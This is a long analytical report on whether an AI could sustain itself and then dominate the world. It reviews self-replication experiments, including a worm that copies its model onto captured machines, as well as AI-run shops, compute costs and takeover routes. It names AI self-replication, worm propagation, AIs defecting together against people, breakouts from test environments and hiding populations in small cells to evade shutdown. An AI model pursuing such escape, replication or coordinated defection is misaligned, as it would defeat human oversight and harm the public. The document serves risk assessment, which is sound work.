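In the main runs, that model ran throughout on a shared pool of the team's own GPUs rather than on captured machines, because the team had too few GPUs to equip every network. In a separate test with real GPUs attached, the worm installed its model on a captured machine and started a new worm there in 22 of 32 attempts. The claim that stolen computing can sustain an AI combines the results of these two experiments. Each is convincing by itself, but the team didn't observe a population running for a week on captured GPUs alone.

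The worm had no income and didn't need any. But the experiment gives little idea of how fast such an AI would lose its machines, because nobody was trying to remove the worm. The network had no antivirus software or active firewalls, and every machine had at least one weakness and could reach all the others, which made spreading easier than it would be against real defenders. But the researchers also deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, and a real attacker would make it harder to find. The results don't show which effect is larger.

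Guan and colleagues also wrote tools for the copying step, because the model kept making errors without them. With the tools, the worm copied itself onto 88% of the machines it had taken over. Whether such help should count against a result depends on whether each new copy would need it again. The worm carries the tools with it, so somebody has to write them only once, and a criminal could do that too. The pool of GPUs stayed in the laboratory, and a worm in the wild would have to replace it. New copies of Palisade's agents would also keep needing the targets that Palisade prepared, because they would have run out of machines to copy themselves to as soon as Palisade stopped supplying them.

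### Agents that run real businesses

Neither of these experiments involved earning money. Some of the best public evidence on whether AI agents can do that comes from Andon Labs, a start-up that puts them in charge of real shops.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop that an agent called Claudius ran in the AI developer's San Francisco office, with Andon Labs as a partner. The shop lost money at first. By December 2025, after Anthropic had given Claudius newer models and better tools, the shop rarely had a loss-making week and had branches in New York and London. One of the most useful changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them to customers.

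The shop still relied on people to approve purchases, stock the shelves and stop the agents from agreeing to an onion futures contract, which American law forbids. Anthropic also added a second agent as Claudius's manager, but it ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots. When Claudius asked to be lenient with a customer, the manager approved about eight times as often as it refused.

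Anthropic doesn't mention what the models cost to run, which could easily be a self-sustaining AI's largest expense. At one point the manager was aiming for $15,000 of revenue in a quarter with a margin of at least 50%, which would have left about $7,500. That would rent one H100 for three months at October's price, with about $1,500 left over, but running a copy of Kimi K3 takes 32 H100s.

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique run by an AI agent called Luna with a budget of $100,000. Luna chose the stock and hired the staff, but forgot to schedule anyone for opening day. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that people helped sign the lease and get the permits, and that Andon Labs formally employs the workers. After about four months the shop was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront,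 3 Employees and $100,000*, which cites the New York Times. A September SFGate report, linked in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), found that the shop was still losing money.

An AI doing business online would avoid some of these costs. The shop's rent is $7,500 a month, so if it came out of Luna's budget, four months of it would account for nearly half the loss. But Luna probably had the large advantage of not paying for computing. It told Sherwood News that Andon Labs handles all of that, although an AI's description of its own set-up is weak evidence.

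Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm that April, run by an agent based on Google's Gemini. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that the café took in $5,700 in its first weeks and spent more than $16,000, some of it on setup. The agent got the electricity connected and the outdoor seating approved. It also bought canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used and 3,000 rubber gloves, apparently because it forgot what it had already ordered.

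These losses are only modest evidence that AI agents can't earn a living. Andon Labs is behind all three businesses, and a shop is hard to run without hands. Writing software or committing fraud would suit an AI better, and anyone whose agent was making money that way would have little reason to publish the accounts. Still, forgetting old orders or being easy to fool would hurt almost any business. Wall Street Journal reporters bankrupted one AI-run vending machine by persuading the agent to give away everything in it, according to Slashdot.

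To support itself on what it earns, an AI would have to make money and copy itself, and neither kind of experiment tested both. The shop agents handled real money but couldn't have copied themselves, because Claude and Gemini have no access to their own weights. Palisade's Qwen agents copied themselves but had no income.

### A forecast for the end of 2026

*Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving* (KvmanThinking, 2025) started an online discussion in November 2025. A commenter called faul_sname wrote that people were probably already telling agents, dozens of times a day, to make money and, after earning twice the cost of their upkeep, to start a second copy with the same instructions and login details. The commenter thought agents weren't yet reliable enough to do this, but guessed that by the end of 2026 "more than zero of them will be".

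This is much easier than the full test. The owner supplies the accounts, nobody is trying to stop the agent, and one success anywhere in the world would be enough. The second "copy" might only be another agent program that calls the same company's model over the internet. In that case, no weights would be copied, and the company could cut off both agents at once.

By Palisade's figures, Qwen3.6-27B costs roughly $730 to $1,460 a month to run, so an agent built on it would need to bring in about $1,500 to $2,900 a month to earn twice its running costs. A competent freelancer can make that much. It is less clear that customers would pay an agent that much when anyone can rent a chip and run the same model.

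None of these experiments had confirmed the forecast by mid-September 2026, three and a half months before its deadline. The forecast could come true without the public hearing about it, and it would be almost impossible to disprove.

### The verdict in September 2026

Set against the full test, the experiments leave different parts blank.

| Experiment | Net income | Copying without help | Survival against opponents |
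|---|---|---|---|
| RepliBench (AISI) | Separate tasks, partly simulated | Separate tasks | Separate tasks |
| Palisade (Air and colleagues) | None | Yes, onto prepared machines | Not tested |
| Worm (Guan and colleagues) | None | Yes, on a prepared network with the team's GPUs | Not tested |
| Project Vend (Anthropic) | Mostly profitable weeks, with computing costs not mentioned | Not tested | Tricksters, but nobody trying to shut it down |
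| Andon Market and the café | Losses | Not tested | Not tested |

As of mid-September 2026, none of this evidence shows that an AI has become self-sustaining. An unpublished case is possible, particularly a small one whose owner is willing to keep it running.

An AI that runs on stolen computing power is probably closer to being demonstrated than one that earns money to pay for it, because small open-weight models can already copy themselves. Nobody has measured how many vulnerable machines with suitable GPUs such an AI could find, or how long it could use them before their owners noticed.

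## Set the upper threshold: what an AI would need in order to dominate

An AI's ability to dominate the world depends as much on everyone else as on the AI itself, whereas its ability to sustain itself depends mostly on its own income and costs.

A rough inequality shows how. Suppose the AI controls resources *A*, and everybody who might oppose it controls *D*. Only a fraction *s* of *D* ever gets used against the AI, because some opponents don't notice the danger, stay out of the fight or distrust each other. The AI gets *q* times as much out of each unit of resources as its opponents do. It can prevail when

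*q* × *A* > *s* × *D*

If an AI's opponents start with 10,000 times its resources and use half of them, and the AI is five times as effective per unit, it has to grow 1,000-fold. This calculation simplifies real conflicts, in which a well-defended target can hold out against a much richer attacker. But an AI can get closer to winning by acquiring more resources (numbers), using them more effectively (quality), or dividing its opponents and recruiting some of them (leverage).

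If the defenders have AI as good as the rogue's, *q* falls to about 1, and the rogue needs more resources than all the opponents who combine against it. Karnofsky considers this "balance of power" in his essay on Cold Takes, and thinks it fails if the AIs have goals of their own and coordinate with each other against people. Suppose AIs run 40% of the opponents' 10,000 units and all defect at once. The rogue side grows from 1 unit to 4,001 and its opponents drop to 6,000, so it could win even at *q* = 1 if its opponents used only half of their remaining units against it. Karnofsky assumes this coordination. Whether AIs from rival developers would side with each other may matter more than how big any one of them grows.

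### Winning by numbers

In that 2022 essay, Karnofsky supposed that AI would never become much smarter than people, and calculated how many AIs one developer could run. He imagined that the first AI able to do everything a remote worker can do would arrive around 2036. Adapting estimates by Cotra, he assumed that training it would take 10³⁰ operations and running it would take 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used to train it could then run it for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is enough for several hundred million AIs to work for a year each. Karnofsky calls these AIs copies, but they correspond to what this report calls instances, because each does one person's work.

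This workforce would be over 1,000 times the size of Google's or Intel's, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expected it to earn money for more chips and find ways to fit more AIs onto each one, which could take the total into the billions. He had this population in mind when he argued that AIs no cleverer than people could still win.

His training run would occupy 32 million H100 chips for a year, with each running at its full speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. That is about twice the world's stock of AI computing power at the start of 2026. One reader also pointed out that a developer might have no money left after training. The answer was that investors who had paid for a speculative project would probably pay as much again once it had worked.

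The bigger problem in applying the argument to a rogue AI is that it assumes access to the developer's training cluster, which an AI loses when it escapes with its weights. Frontier models commonly train on tens of thousands of GPUs, according to Epoch AI, but need only a few dozen to run. A developer with 50,000 GPUs could therefore run about 1,400 copies at 36 GPUs each, while an escaped AI would have to find 36 GPUs to run its first copy.

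Karnofsky argues that people would do most of the multiplying themselves. Companies would install AIs throughout the economy because it was profitable, and the AIs would mostly behave well until they had a chance to act together. The AIs would only need to arrange a place to operate that people couldn't shut down, perhaps on property that a human ally officially owned. He thinks a world in which people kept AI to a small share of the available chips could be even more dangerous, because a single escaped AI would have little competition for the rest.

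The two cases have different weaknesses. The first requires a huge number of AIs from several developers to follow the plan without any of them revealing it. The second requires the AI to acquire its own chips, so their price matters.

### What a hundred million instances would cost

Suppose an AI runs 100 million instances, each able to do one person's work. That is only 2% of the world's working-age population, but if the instances ran around the clock, they would work as many hours as 420 million people on a 40-hour week. If each copy runs 100 instances, the AI needs a million copies. At eight GPUs per copy and the earlier example's $16 an hour for each copy, it would need 8 million GPUs and about $140 billion a year.

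Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that all the AI chips sold so far add up to more than 15 million H100 equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates that estimate to January 2026 and reports that the hardware needs over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City consumes. The AI would therefore need more than half the world's stock and about as much electricity as New York City. OpenAI, which has around a billion users, had an estimated 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*.

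Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of these chips, which leaves about 4.4 million H100 equivalents for everyone else. Even if the AI used all of those, it would need about 3.6 million more from the five companies to reach 8 million.

It is easier to imagine the AI getting the money than the chips. Sytsma's RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) cites global spending on cloud infrastructure of about $410 billion a year, roughly three times the AI's bill. But that bill assumes a low price of $16. At October's $2.74 per GPU-hour, it would be $192 billion, and a customer trying to rent half the world's AI chips would push the hourly price far above $2.74.

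The result also depends heavily on how many instances a copy can run.

| Instances per copy | Copies needed | GPUs needed | Cost per year at $16 per copy-hour | Compared with 15 million H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 million | 800 million | $14 trillion | 53 times the stock |
| 10 | 10 million | 80 million | $1.4 trillion | 5 times the stock |
| 100 | 1 million | 8 million | $140 billion | 53% of the stock |
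| 1,000 | 100,000 | 800,000 | $14 billion | 5% of the stock |

Karnofsky's assumptions imply about ten instances per H100, close to the 12.5 per GPU in the row for 100 instances. Today's best open-weight models need much more compute per instance. Hyperstack's Kimi K3 server handled at most 49 requests at once on 32 H100s. At that rate, 100 million instances would take 65 million H100s, more than four times the January stock, and cost about $1.6 trillion a year. Nobody has shown that a Kimi K3 instance can replace a human worker.

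But the stock is growing fast. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that it tripled in 2025. If it kept growing at that rate, it would have reached about 34 million H100 equivalents by October 2026, and 8 million would be less than a quarter of it. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written in 2025, projects that the stock will reach 100 million by the end of 2027, when 8 million would be 8%. This growth makes the chips easier to find but doesn't necessarily make the AI stronger, because most of the other 92% would be running AIs that work for other people.

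A rogue AI's disadvantage in numbers may also grow over time. Epoch AI models the output of an AI workforce as proportional to *I* × *T*ᶜ, where *I* is the computing power used to run the model, *T* is the computing power used to train it, and *c* is around 1. A developer with twice as many chips can run twice as many copies of a model trained with twice the computing power, so it gets about four times the output. This relationship holds only over a few orders of magnitude. A rogue AI with 1% of its developer's chips would start with about 1% of the developer's output, since both would be running the same weights. After both sides had trained successors on their own hardware, its share could drop to 0.01% unless it kept stealing better weights.

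### Winning by quality

A few copies might be enough if each was far better than any human group at strategy or invention. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an online post about which AI milestones matter, defines a "strategically superhuman" agent as better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action. The relevant skills are those of outstanding chief executives, military officers and statesmen, such as predicting how people will behave, building coalitions and carrying out plans that take years. Such an agent could be hopeless at many other things, such as solving a Rubik's Cube, and pay someone to do them if needed.

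In the comments on the post, one reader objected that people with AI advisers would also get better at strategy, so the threshold would keep rising and a rogue AI might never reach it. The author accepted that the threshold would move, but expected AIs to copy most of the improvements, except changes to people themselves, such as brain implants.

Another reader imagined a brilliant agent on a laptop with hardly any money, and doubted that humanity would have much to fear from it. The author replied that this agent wouldn't count as strategically superhuman, because the term covers what an agent can do in its actual situation, with the resources it has. That answers the objection but makes the term less useful as a measure of capability. It describes *q* × *A* rather than *q*, so testing a model alone couldn't show whether it had crossed the threshold. The reader did accept that an AI with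 better-than-human strategy and $10 billion could do a fair amount of damage. At the example price, that much money would rent about 70,000 copies for a year.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the resources an AI would need to dominate could be almost negligible. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that today's language models are the wrong kind of algorithm and that somebody will eventually find a much better one, closer to how the brain learns. He guesses that something like one gaming GPU could train a human-level AI of this kind from scratch and run it at human speed. Once the new approach was doing anything impressive, he thinks, reaching superintelligence might take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. He says *AI 2027* estimates millions of person-years for the same step.

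Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. Its design has to fit into a fairly small genome, and it evolved for life on the savannah, yet people have used it, unchanged, to invent farming, computers and rockets. So a compact, general learning algorithm must exist. But the brain doesn't show that researchers are close to finding that algorithm, or that a GPU could run it as efficiently as neurons do. Byrnes says that his is a minority view, and estimates that over 95% of people working on AI safety and governance expect language models to lead smoothly to superintelligence. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he also cites a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus that human-level AI will need orders of magnitude more computing power than he thinks.

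One less extreme version of this idea comes from a participant in the debate over *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2*, who expected software improvements to be worth one to three orders of magnitude before progress had to wait for slow, expensive changes to hardware. The participant's central guess was a 100-fold gain over 6 to 12 months. If that meant 100 times as many equally capable instances per chip, the 8 million GPUs in the illustration would fall to 80,000, and the $140 billion to $1.4 billion. OpenAI had over twenty times that much hardware at the end of 2025. With such a gain, a frontier developer could easily run 100 million instances, but an escaped copy on eight GPUs would still need 10,000 times as much hardware.

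The most serious objection to the quality route is that thinking can't replace experiments. In an online exchange with Byrnes, a critic accepted, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence might need hardly any hardware, then asked how it would free itself from human supply chains. It might invent machines that could build anything from local materials, but the critic expected this to take at least a year of real-world trials, and probably much longer. AI has learned board games very quickly because it can play millions of games, knows exactly who won and loses nothing by failing, but chemists and engineers have none of these advantages.

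This is a good argument about inventing physical technology. A cleverer AI would choose its experiments better and need fewer of them, but materials would still take time to grow and machines would still take time to wear out. The argument is weaker for finance, software or persuasion, where results come back in minutes or days. Byrnes replied that the AI wouldn't need exotic inventions, because it could get people to do what it wanted by hiring, bribing, tricking or threatening them. In that case, its advantage would depend on how well it could use other people's resources, and there is some historical evidence for this.

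### Winning through other people

Kokotajlo used three early sixteenth-century conquests to argue that a small force can defeat a vastly larger one. Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztecs, Francisco Pizarro conquered the Incas, and Afonso de Albuquerque captured key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. He was responding to the view, which he attributed to Grace and Christiano among others, that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to dominate it.

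Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as the Aztec capital had, and the capital could also call on its vassal states. Spain and Portugal sent some reinforcements, but far less than their full strength. The invaders' weapons were better, but not invincible. Kokotajlo asks what would have happened if Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and gone home. He doubts these warriors would have conquered Mexico, even though they knew the country far better.

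He attributes the rest to strategy and diplomacy. The conquistadors knew which promises they could safely break and how to win local allies, while their opponents often misjudged them. They also had experience to draw on, since Pizarro could learn from Cortés and the Portuguese had been taking ports and building forts around Africa for more than a century. This is why he compares an AI to an adviser in a human war who ends up as the real ruler of the winning side.

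The main objection was disease. Smallpox, measles and other Old World illnesses devastated American societies, and critics cited several well-known histories that treat disease as the chief cause of the conquests. Kokotajlo replied that disease didn't help the Portuguese in Asia, and that it could have reduced American societies' strength by 90% at most. If a force can normally conquer a region 10,000 times its size, that correction still leaves a factor of 1,000.

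But a society that loses 90% of its people may lose much more than 90% of its power, because its chain of command collapses. Another participant put the loss of power at 99.9% or more. At 99.9%, the factor of 10,000 falls to 10, which good weapons and some luck could explain. Kokotajlo at first conceded that such conquests might need a time of chaos, but withdrew this after reading three long histories of the period. The number is still disputed. One participant proposed a survey of how other societies fared after losing most of their people, but nobody in the discussion carried it out.

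Other readers thought he had underrated the technology. Europeans had taken centuries to learn how infantry could stop a cavalry charge, and the Incas had to learn it during the invasion. Later Inca forces were more used to horses and did better in open battle.

Counting only the Spanish also exaggerates the mismatch, because Cortés started with a few hundred men and got local rebels to supply the rest of his power. An AI would need to do the same. Leverage would let it own fewer resources, but it would still have to command just as many.

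Robert Clive did something similar in Bengal for the East India Company, a private firm that had told him to stay out of local politics. He won the Battle of Plassey in 1757 partly because Mir Jafar, the opposing commander, had agreed to change sides and brought much of his army with him. The company made £2.5 million from the victory and later gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes. Japan is a counterexample, since it was far behind the Western powers in the 1850s but kept its independence and caught up.

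An AI would have some advantages over the conquistadors and some disadvantages. It could run thousands of negotiations at once and apply what it learned in one to all the others. But it would have no earlier AI takeover to learn from, whereas Pizarro could follow Cortés's example. The Aztecs had never heard of Spain, but people have been writing about AI takeover for decades and can ask other AIs for advice. Cortés and Pizarro could also present themselves as envoys of a powerful king, which probably helped them get a hearing. An escaped AI would have no such backing and would have to hide what it was or find a human sponsor.

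Gaining power through an institution can also be slow. Byrnes cited Stalin as someone who became a dictator with ordinary human intelligence. His critic replied that Stalin already held high office in the ruling party and spent a long time making and breaking alliances before he had full control.

### Whether a dominant AI could still need people

An AI that won with the help of human allies would still need people to maintain the power stations. History supports Cotra's view that this dependence doesn't rule out domination, since every ruler so far has depended on the labour of the people he ruled. Only an AI that meant to kill everyone would have to be self-sufficient first.

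The number of people the AI needs still matters. In her debate with Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guessed that keeping today's AI population running takes tens of millions of people. An AI that depended on so many would have to keep a large part of the economy running and its workers willing to work. If it needed only thousands or hundreds, a few volunteers and some coerced people might be enough. Cotra and Lee agree that the current number is far higher than that.

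Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that she thinks full self-sufficiency could come within five years. Her median is ten years or less, while Lee's is fifty. Lee gives self-sufficiency less than a 10% chance of coming within twenty years and a 10% to 20% chance of never happening.

Lee bases his scepticism on robots he has reported on. Six years before the debate, he visited a company whose sidewalk robots were delivering lunches, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Humanoid robots face harder problems. Their hands are much less sensitive than human ones, and a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor can't compete with a human body that lasts for decades. Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job with specialised machines and hire a person for the rest,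 because that will usually be cheaper.

Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their AI than by their bodies. Factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids a year, and better AI could make those bodies useful. If production starts at 10,000 a year and doubles annually, the total would pass 1 million in the seventh year, 10 million in the tenth and 100 million in the fourteenth. Cotra believes an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, so her ten-year forecast is possible on these assumptions, but it leaves little room for delay and the robots would have to last. Lee talks about 100 million to a billion robots, which would take 14 to 17 years even if nothing went wrong.

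They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee suspects that if everyone in the chip industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra answers that chip factories are a bottleneck for AI companies, so the companies have a strong reason to train AIs on this work. Without that training, she argues, a sufficiently intelligent AI could do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

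Lee's evidence seems stronger for the next few years, because it comes from machines operating on real streets. It is less informative about a world in which AI is much better than people at engineering. Cotra gives some weight to a route without humanoid robots, in which superintelligent AIs direct laboratory work towards tiny self-replicating machines based on biology. Lee thinks that might take decades too.

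Byrnes imagines a more radical scenario in which everyone suddenly dies, leaving one very capable AI on a chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots scavenge more chips and panels to run more AIs, and build more robots from spare parts. The AI would have decades to recreate a chip industry before the old chips wore out. His critic replied that the power grid would fail within days or weeks and everything would stop.

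Both could be right, because they assume different hardware. An AI that needs one gaming GPU can run on a few solar panels, without the grid. According to Epoch AI's figures, each H100 equivalent draws nearly 700 watts, so a copy of Kimi K3 on 32 H100s needs over 20 kilowatts around the clock, far more than the roof of a house can supply. The critic therefore has the better argument about AI like today's.

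In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra also describes "AI production supremacy", a point at which AIs collectively would undoubtedly have crossed the upper threshold. By then, removing people from every stage of making and running AI, from the power plants to the chip factories, would speed up the process. Every country would depend on a fully automated military, and the AIs could easily take over if they wanted to. The threshold can't be higher than this point, but it could be much lower, particularly if people cooperate with the AIs.

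### Economic dominance without a fight

A lead that compounds for long enough could also make opposition hopeless. Sytsma models this with two economies, a leader and a follower, which differ in how good their AI is, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Better AI encourages wider use, at a rate *ρ*. Wider use generates experience that improves the AI, at a rate *β*. Pulling the other way, the follower copies the leader's technology and catches up in using it. The rates *λ*ₓ and *λ*_z describe how the gaps in quality and use would change by themselves, and are negative if the gaps would shrink. When hardware is plentiful, investment is quick and both gaps would shrink by themselves, the lead still compounds if

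*β* × *ρ* > *λ*ₓ × *λ*_z

If each gap would shrink at a rate of 0.2 a year, the right-hand side is 0.04. When *β* and *ρ* are both 0.9, the left-hand side is 0.81 and the leader pulls away. When both are 0.1, it is 0.01 and the follower catches up. So permanent dominance doesn't require AI that improves itself. If better AI speeds up the leader's own AI research enough to make *λ*ₓ positive, the gap in quality grows even if wider use adds nothing to it.

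Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with a wide range of values. The follower caught up in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. A leader that far ahead, investing 10% of its income in hardware, would spend ten times the follower's annual income on hardware each year. Of the simulations that reached this 100-fold gap, 96% had a positive *λ*ₓ and took about ten years on average to reach it. The other 4% took longer and mostly came from leaders reinvesting their income in hardware.

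These shares aren't probabilities, because they depend on the range Sytsma chose for *λ*ₓ. Sytsma drew it evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so more than 60% of the simulations began with a self-reinforcing lead in technology. The model also assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and that its owners never lose control of it. Its most useful result for judging the gap between a self-sustaining AI and a dominant one is that a lead can become permanent through ordinary investment, without a sudden breakthrough or a war.

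But feedback that entrenches the leader would make it harder for an escaped AI to catch up, because the AI starts as the follower. The example copy earns $20 an hour, or about $175,000 a year, in a world economy of about $100 trillion. An AI already running the leading economy could instead inherit its lead.

### How large the gap is on each route

The table starts from the example copy, with its eight GPUs and 100 instances. For numbers, quality and leverage, it arbitrarily treats 100 million human-level instances as a match for the opposition. Matching the whole working-age population would take 50 times as many, which adds 1.7 orders of magnitude.

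The leverage estimate divides the million copies by the disadvantage that the conquistadors may have overcome. A factor of 1,000 to 10,000 leaves 100 to 1,000 copies, which would cost $14 million to $140 million a year, an amount a successful criminal group could afford. A factor of 10 leaves 100,000 copies, at $14 billion a year. This is the least certain calculation in the table because it applies ratios from three human conquests to copies of an AI. The estimate for numbers is much more certain, provided that human-level instances exist, because it uses chip counts and rental prices. The smallest estimate, Byrnes's, depends on an algorithm that nobody has found.

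| Route | Gap in resources | Gap in capability | What would shrink it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | About 6 orders of magnitude, or 5 to 7 with 1,000 to 10 instances per copy | Small once an instance can do a skilled person's work | AIs that people are already running join in |
| Quality | Close to 0 in Byrnes's view; 3 to 5 if better software gains 1 to 3 | No agreed unit; 0 to 30 person-years of research for Byrnes, millions in *AI 2027* | A far more efficient algorithm |
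| Leverage | 2 to 3 on Kokotajlo's reading of the conquests; about 5 if disease did most of the work | Somewhat better than its rivals at strategy and diplomacy | A divided opposition and a powerful human sponsor |
| Economic growth | Nearly 9 to match the world's income | Able to replace human labour throughout the economy | Starting inside the leading economy |

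## Estimate how long the crossing would take

One copy has to double 20 times to become a million, roughly the number needed to run 100 million instances. In the earlier example, the number of copies doubles every 87 hours if they pool their money and never stop running, so the crossing would take 72 days. It would take 20 months at one doubling a month and 20 years at one doubling a year.

The 72-day estimate can't be right. Half of the growth happens in the last doubling, so in its final 87 hours the AI would have to find 4 million GPUs, more than a quarter of the world's AI chips at the start of 2026. It would also have to find work for a million copies, which at $20 an hour would earn $175 billion a year, over 40% of what the world spends on cloud infrastructure. The 87-hour doubling time holds only if there is always another customer and another chip at the same price, and no copy ever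 disappears. These conditions might roughly hold for one copy for a few weeks, but not for a million.

### Customers, chips and detection

Some AI agents already have trouble finding customers. Dagens PS's *AI föder AI, medan agenter tigger pengar för ”överlevnad”* describes iLands, a platform whose agents must pay for their own computing. The company counted more than 89,000 agents in early October 2026. In September, 173 were dormant because they had run out of money. An agent called Wren offered a local newspaper a 700-word article for $75 and noted in its log that it had earned nothing and could last five more days. Another had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20.

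The dormant agents are a tiny share of the total, but the others aren't necessarily earning enough to cover their costs. They may be newer, or have started with more money. Many of them are probably trying to sell much the same thing, as the copies of a single rogue AI would be.

The supply of chips sets a slower pace. The world's stock tripled in 2025, doubling every seven and a half months, and an AI can grow faster than that only by increasing its share. Suppose it starts with 8 GPUs out of 34 million, doubles every month until it holds 1% of the stock, and then keeps that share. It reaches 1% after about 18 months, with about 210,000 copies, and needs another 17 months to reach a million. If its share stops rising at 0.1%, the whole crossing takes five years.

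Household devices could add to the supply. UA.News' *Autonomous AI Could Spread Over the Internet* (2026) reports that in a study Anthropic published on 12 October, researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android television boxes costing about $55 each. The model produced only 0.39 tokens a second, according to *The AI That Refuses to Die*, an investment newsletter from Banyan Hill. At that speed, a million-token job would take about a month. Running 100 million such instances would require 1.5 billion boxes.

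Anthropic also tested copying on eight virtual devices that the researchers had made easy to enter. An open-weight model called GLM-5.2 spread to all eight in four of five trials, but it installed a smaller model that hadn't done any of the copying. Anthropic expects small models to be capable of the whole process by the end of 2026. Such an AI would be very slow, but 444's *Az Anthropic szerint hónapokra lehetünk attól, hogy az AI önállóan terjedjen* (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that it would be hard to remove because no single switch would turn it off.

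Detection is the hardest of these limits to put a number on. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) states the basic condition, which is that new instances must come online faster than defenders take old ones down. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, work out what happens to this condition if the agents help each other. In their model, *N* agents make a joint attempt to gain more computing, which succeeds with probability *p*(*N*). A success adds *κ* new agents for each existing one, and a fraction *μ* of the agents disappears during each attempt. The population grows if

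*κ* × *p*(*N*) > *μ*

They assume that each doubling of the population reduces the chance of failure by the same proportion:

*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*₀) × (*N*/*N*₀)^(−*β*)

Here *p*₀ is the success rate of a group of size *N*₀, and *β* measures how much the agents gain from working together. In one of their examples, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time but need 20% to break even. With *β* at 0.035, each doubling of the group removes only 2.4% of the failures. A population of more than about 463 still grows, while a smaller one dies out even though its agents are just as capable.

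Growth just above that size is slow. Suppose the agents make one attempt a day, a success adds one agent for every two agents, and a tenth of the agents disappear each day. A thousand agents then take 65 days to double, ten thousand take 17 days, and a million take about a week. Collaboration therefore makes the start difficult and the later stages faster, while a shortage of customers or chips would do the opposite.

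The difficult start matters less if many agents go rogue together. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI recently had about 10,000 agents working on one mathematical problem. At 100 instances per copy, that is 100 copies, and starting with that many would skip nearly 7 of the 20 doublings. But these agents run on OpenAI's hardware and would lose it if they escaped.

The model favours growth by assuming that chips never become scarce and that a large population is no easier to detect than a small one. Crawley and Tanaka do not claim that any real population is near such a threshold. OpenAI's published results on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of at most 16 agents.

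### How large a hidden population could get

In November 2024, METR analysed a scenario it called rogue replication. First, a capable model's weights get out through theft, publication or the model's own actions. Copies of the model then earn money, buy computing power and grow into a large population that evades shutdown and can do serious harm. METR found no decisive barrier to this. It estimated that rogue AIs would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they took over 5% of the fraud in which criminals impersonate a boss or supplier by email.

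If they made $300 million a year and spent it all on computing at the example's $16 an hour, they could run about 2,100 copies, or 210,000 instances. One copy could grow to 2,100 in 11 doublings, but it would then need another source of income to keep growing. It would still be nearly nine doublings short of a million copies.

METR also thought that authorities would find it impractical to shut down a network of small, hidden computing clusters. Earlier that year, Hjalmar Wijk of METR had argued that rogue AIs might split into dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security. He compared them to insurgencies and hacker networks, which governments have struggled to eliminate despite enormous effort.

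Splitting the copies into separate cells hides a small population much better than one big enough to dominate. With 2,100 copies in 100 cells, each cell has about 170 GPUs and draws 120 kilowatts, which could pass for a small business. With a million copies, each of the 100 cells would have 80,000 GPUs and draw 56 megawatts. Using 50,000 cells instead would make each one small again, but the AI would have to find 50,000 sites and keep the people at each of them quiet.

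METR nevertheless gave rogue replication lower priority than other threats. Wijk thought roughly human-level rogue AIs might be difficult to shut down completely, but he expected the world to keep them from getting most of the GPUs. He thought they would probably need much greater abilities, many more resources or an existing role somewhere sensitive, such as the military, to take over.

The Rogue Replication variant of *AI 2027* starts faster. Its AI population grows from 100,000 instances in November 2026 to about a million by the following April, doubling every six weeks. A million instances amount to only 10,000 copies, which is still almost seven doublings short. Rogue Replication projects that the population will stop at a few million instances because the models are too large for more to run.

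So far, events have moved more slowly than in the scenario, where the first rogue AIs appear in mid-2026. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, October 2026) still describes full escape as hypothetical. It reports that AIs have broken out of their test environments and into other companies' systems, but that none is known to have fully escaped.

### Segerie and Ngo on the point of no return

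Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, an AI safety researcher in France, argued in 2024 that the point of no return comes long before an AI can dominate. He expected that by the time an AI could replicate, hide and adapt, people would already be sharing its weights online, where nobody could delete them. Shutting down the internet would eventually starve cities, and the AI would only have to survive in one place to spread again. Selection would then favour the copies best at resisting shutdown and gaining power. Segerie put the chance of an irreversible, gradual loss of control at 60% if AIs reached this stage. He didn't expect the first such AIs to kill everyone, and he acknowledged that their evolution might be slow or level off.

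*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the same argument, warning of AIs optimised "for survival and spread rather than human values". Anthropic's researchers also take the first half of that argument seriously. According to 444, they want people to slow such AIs down and prepare for a world that can no longer get rid of them. But being impossible to eradicate is a long way from being dominant, since old computer viruses are still around and haven't taken over anything.

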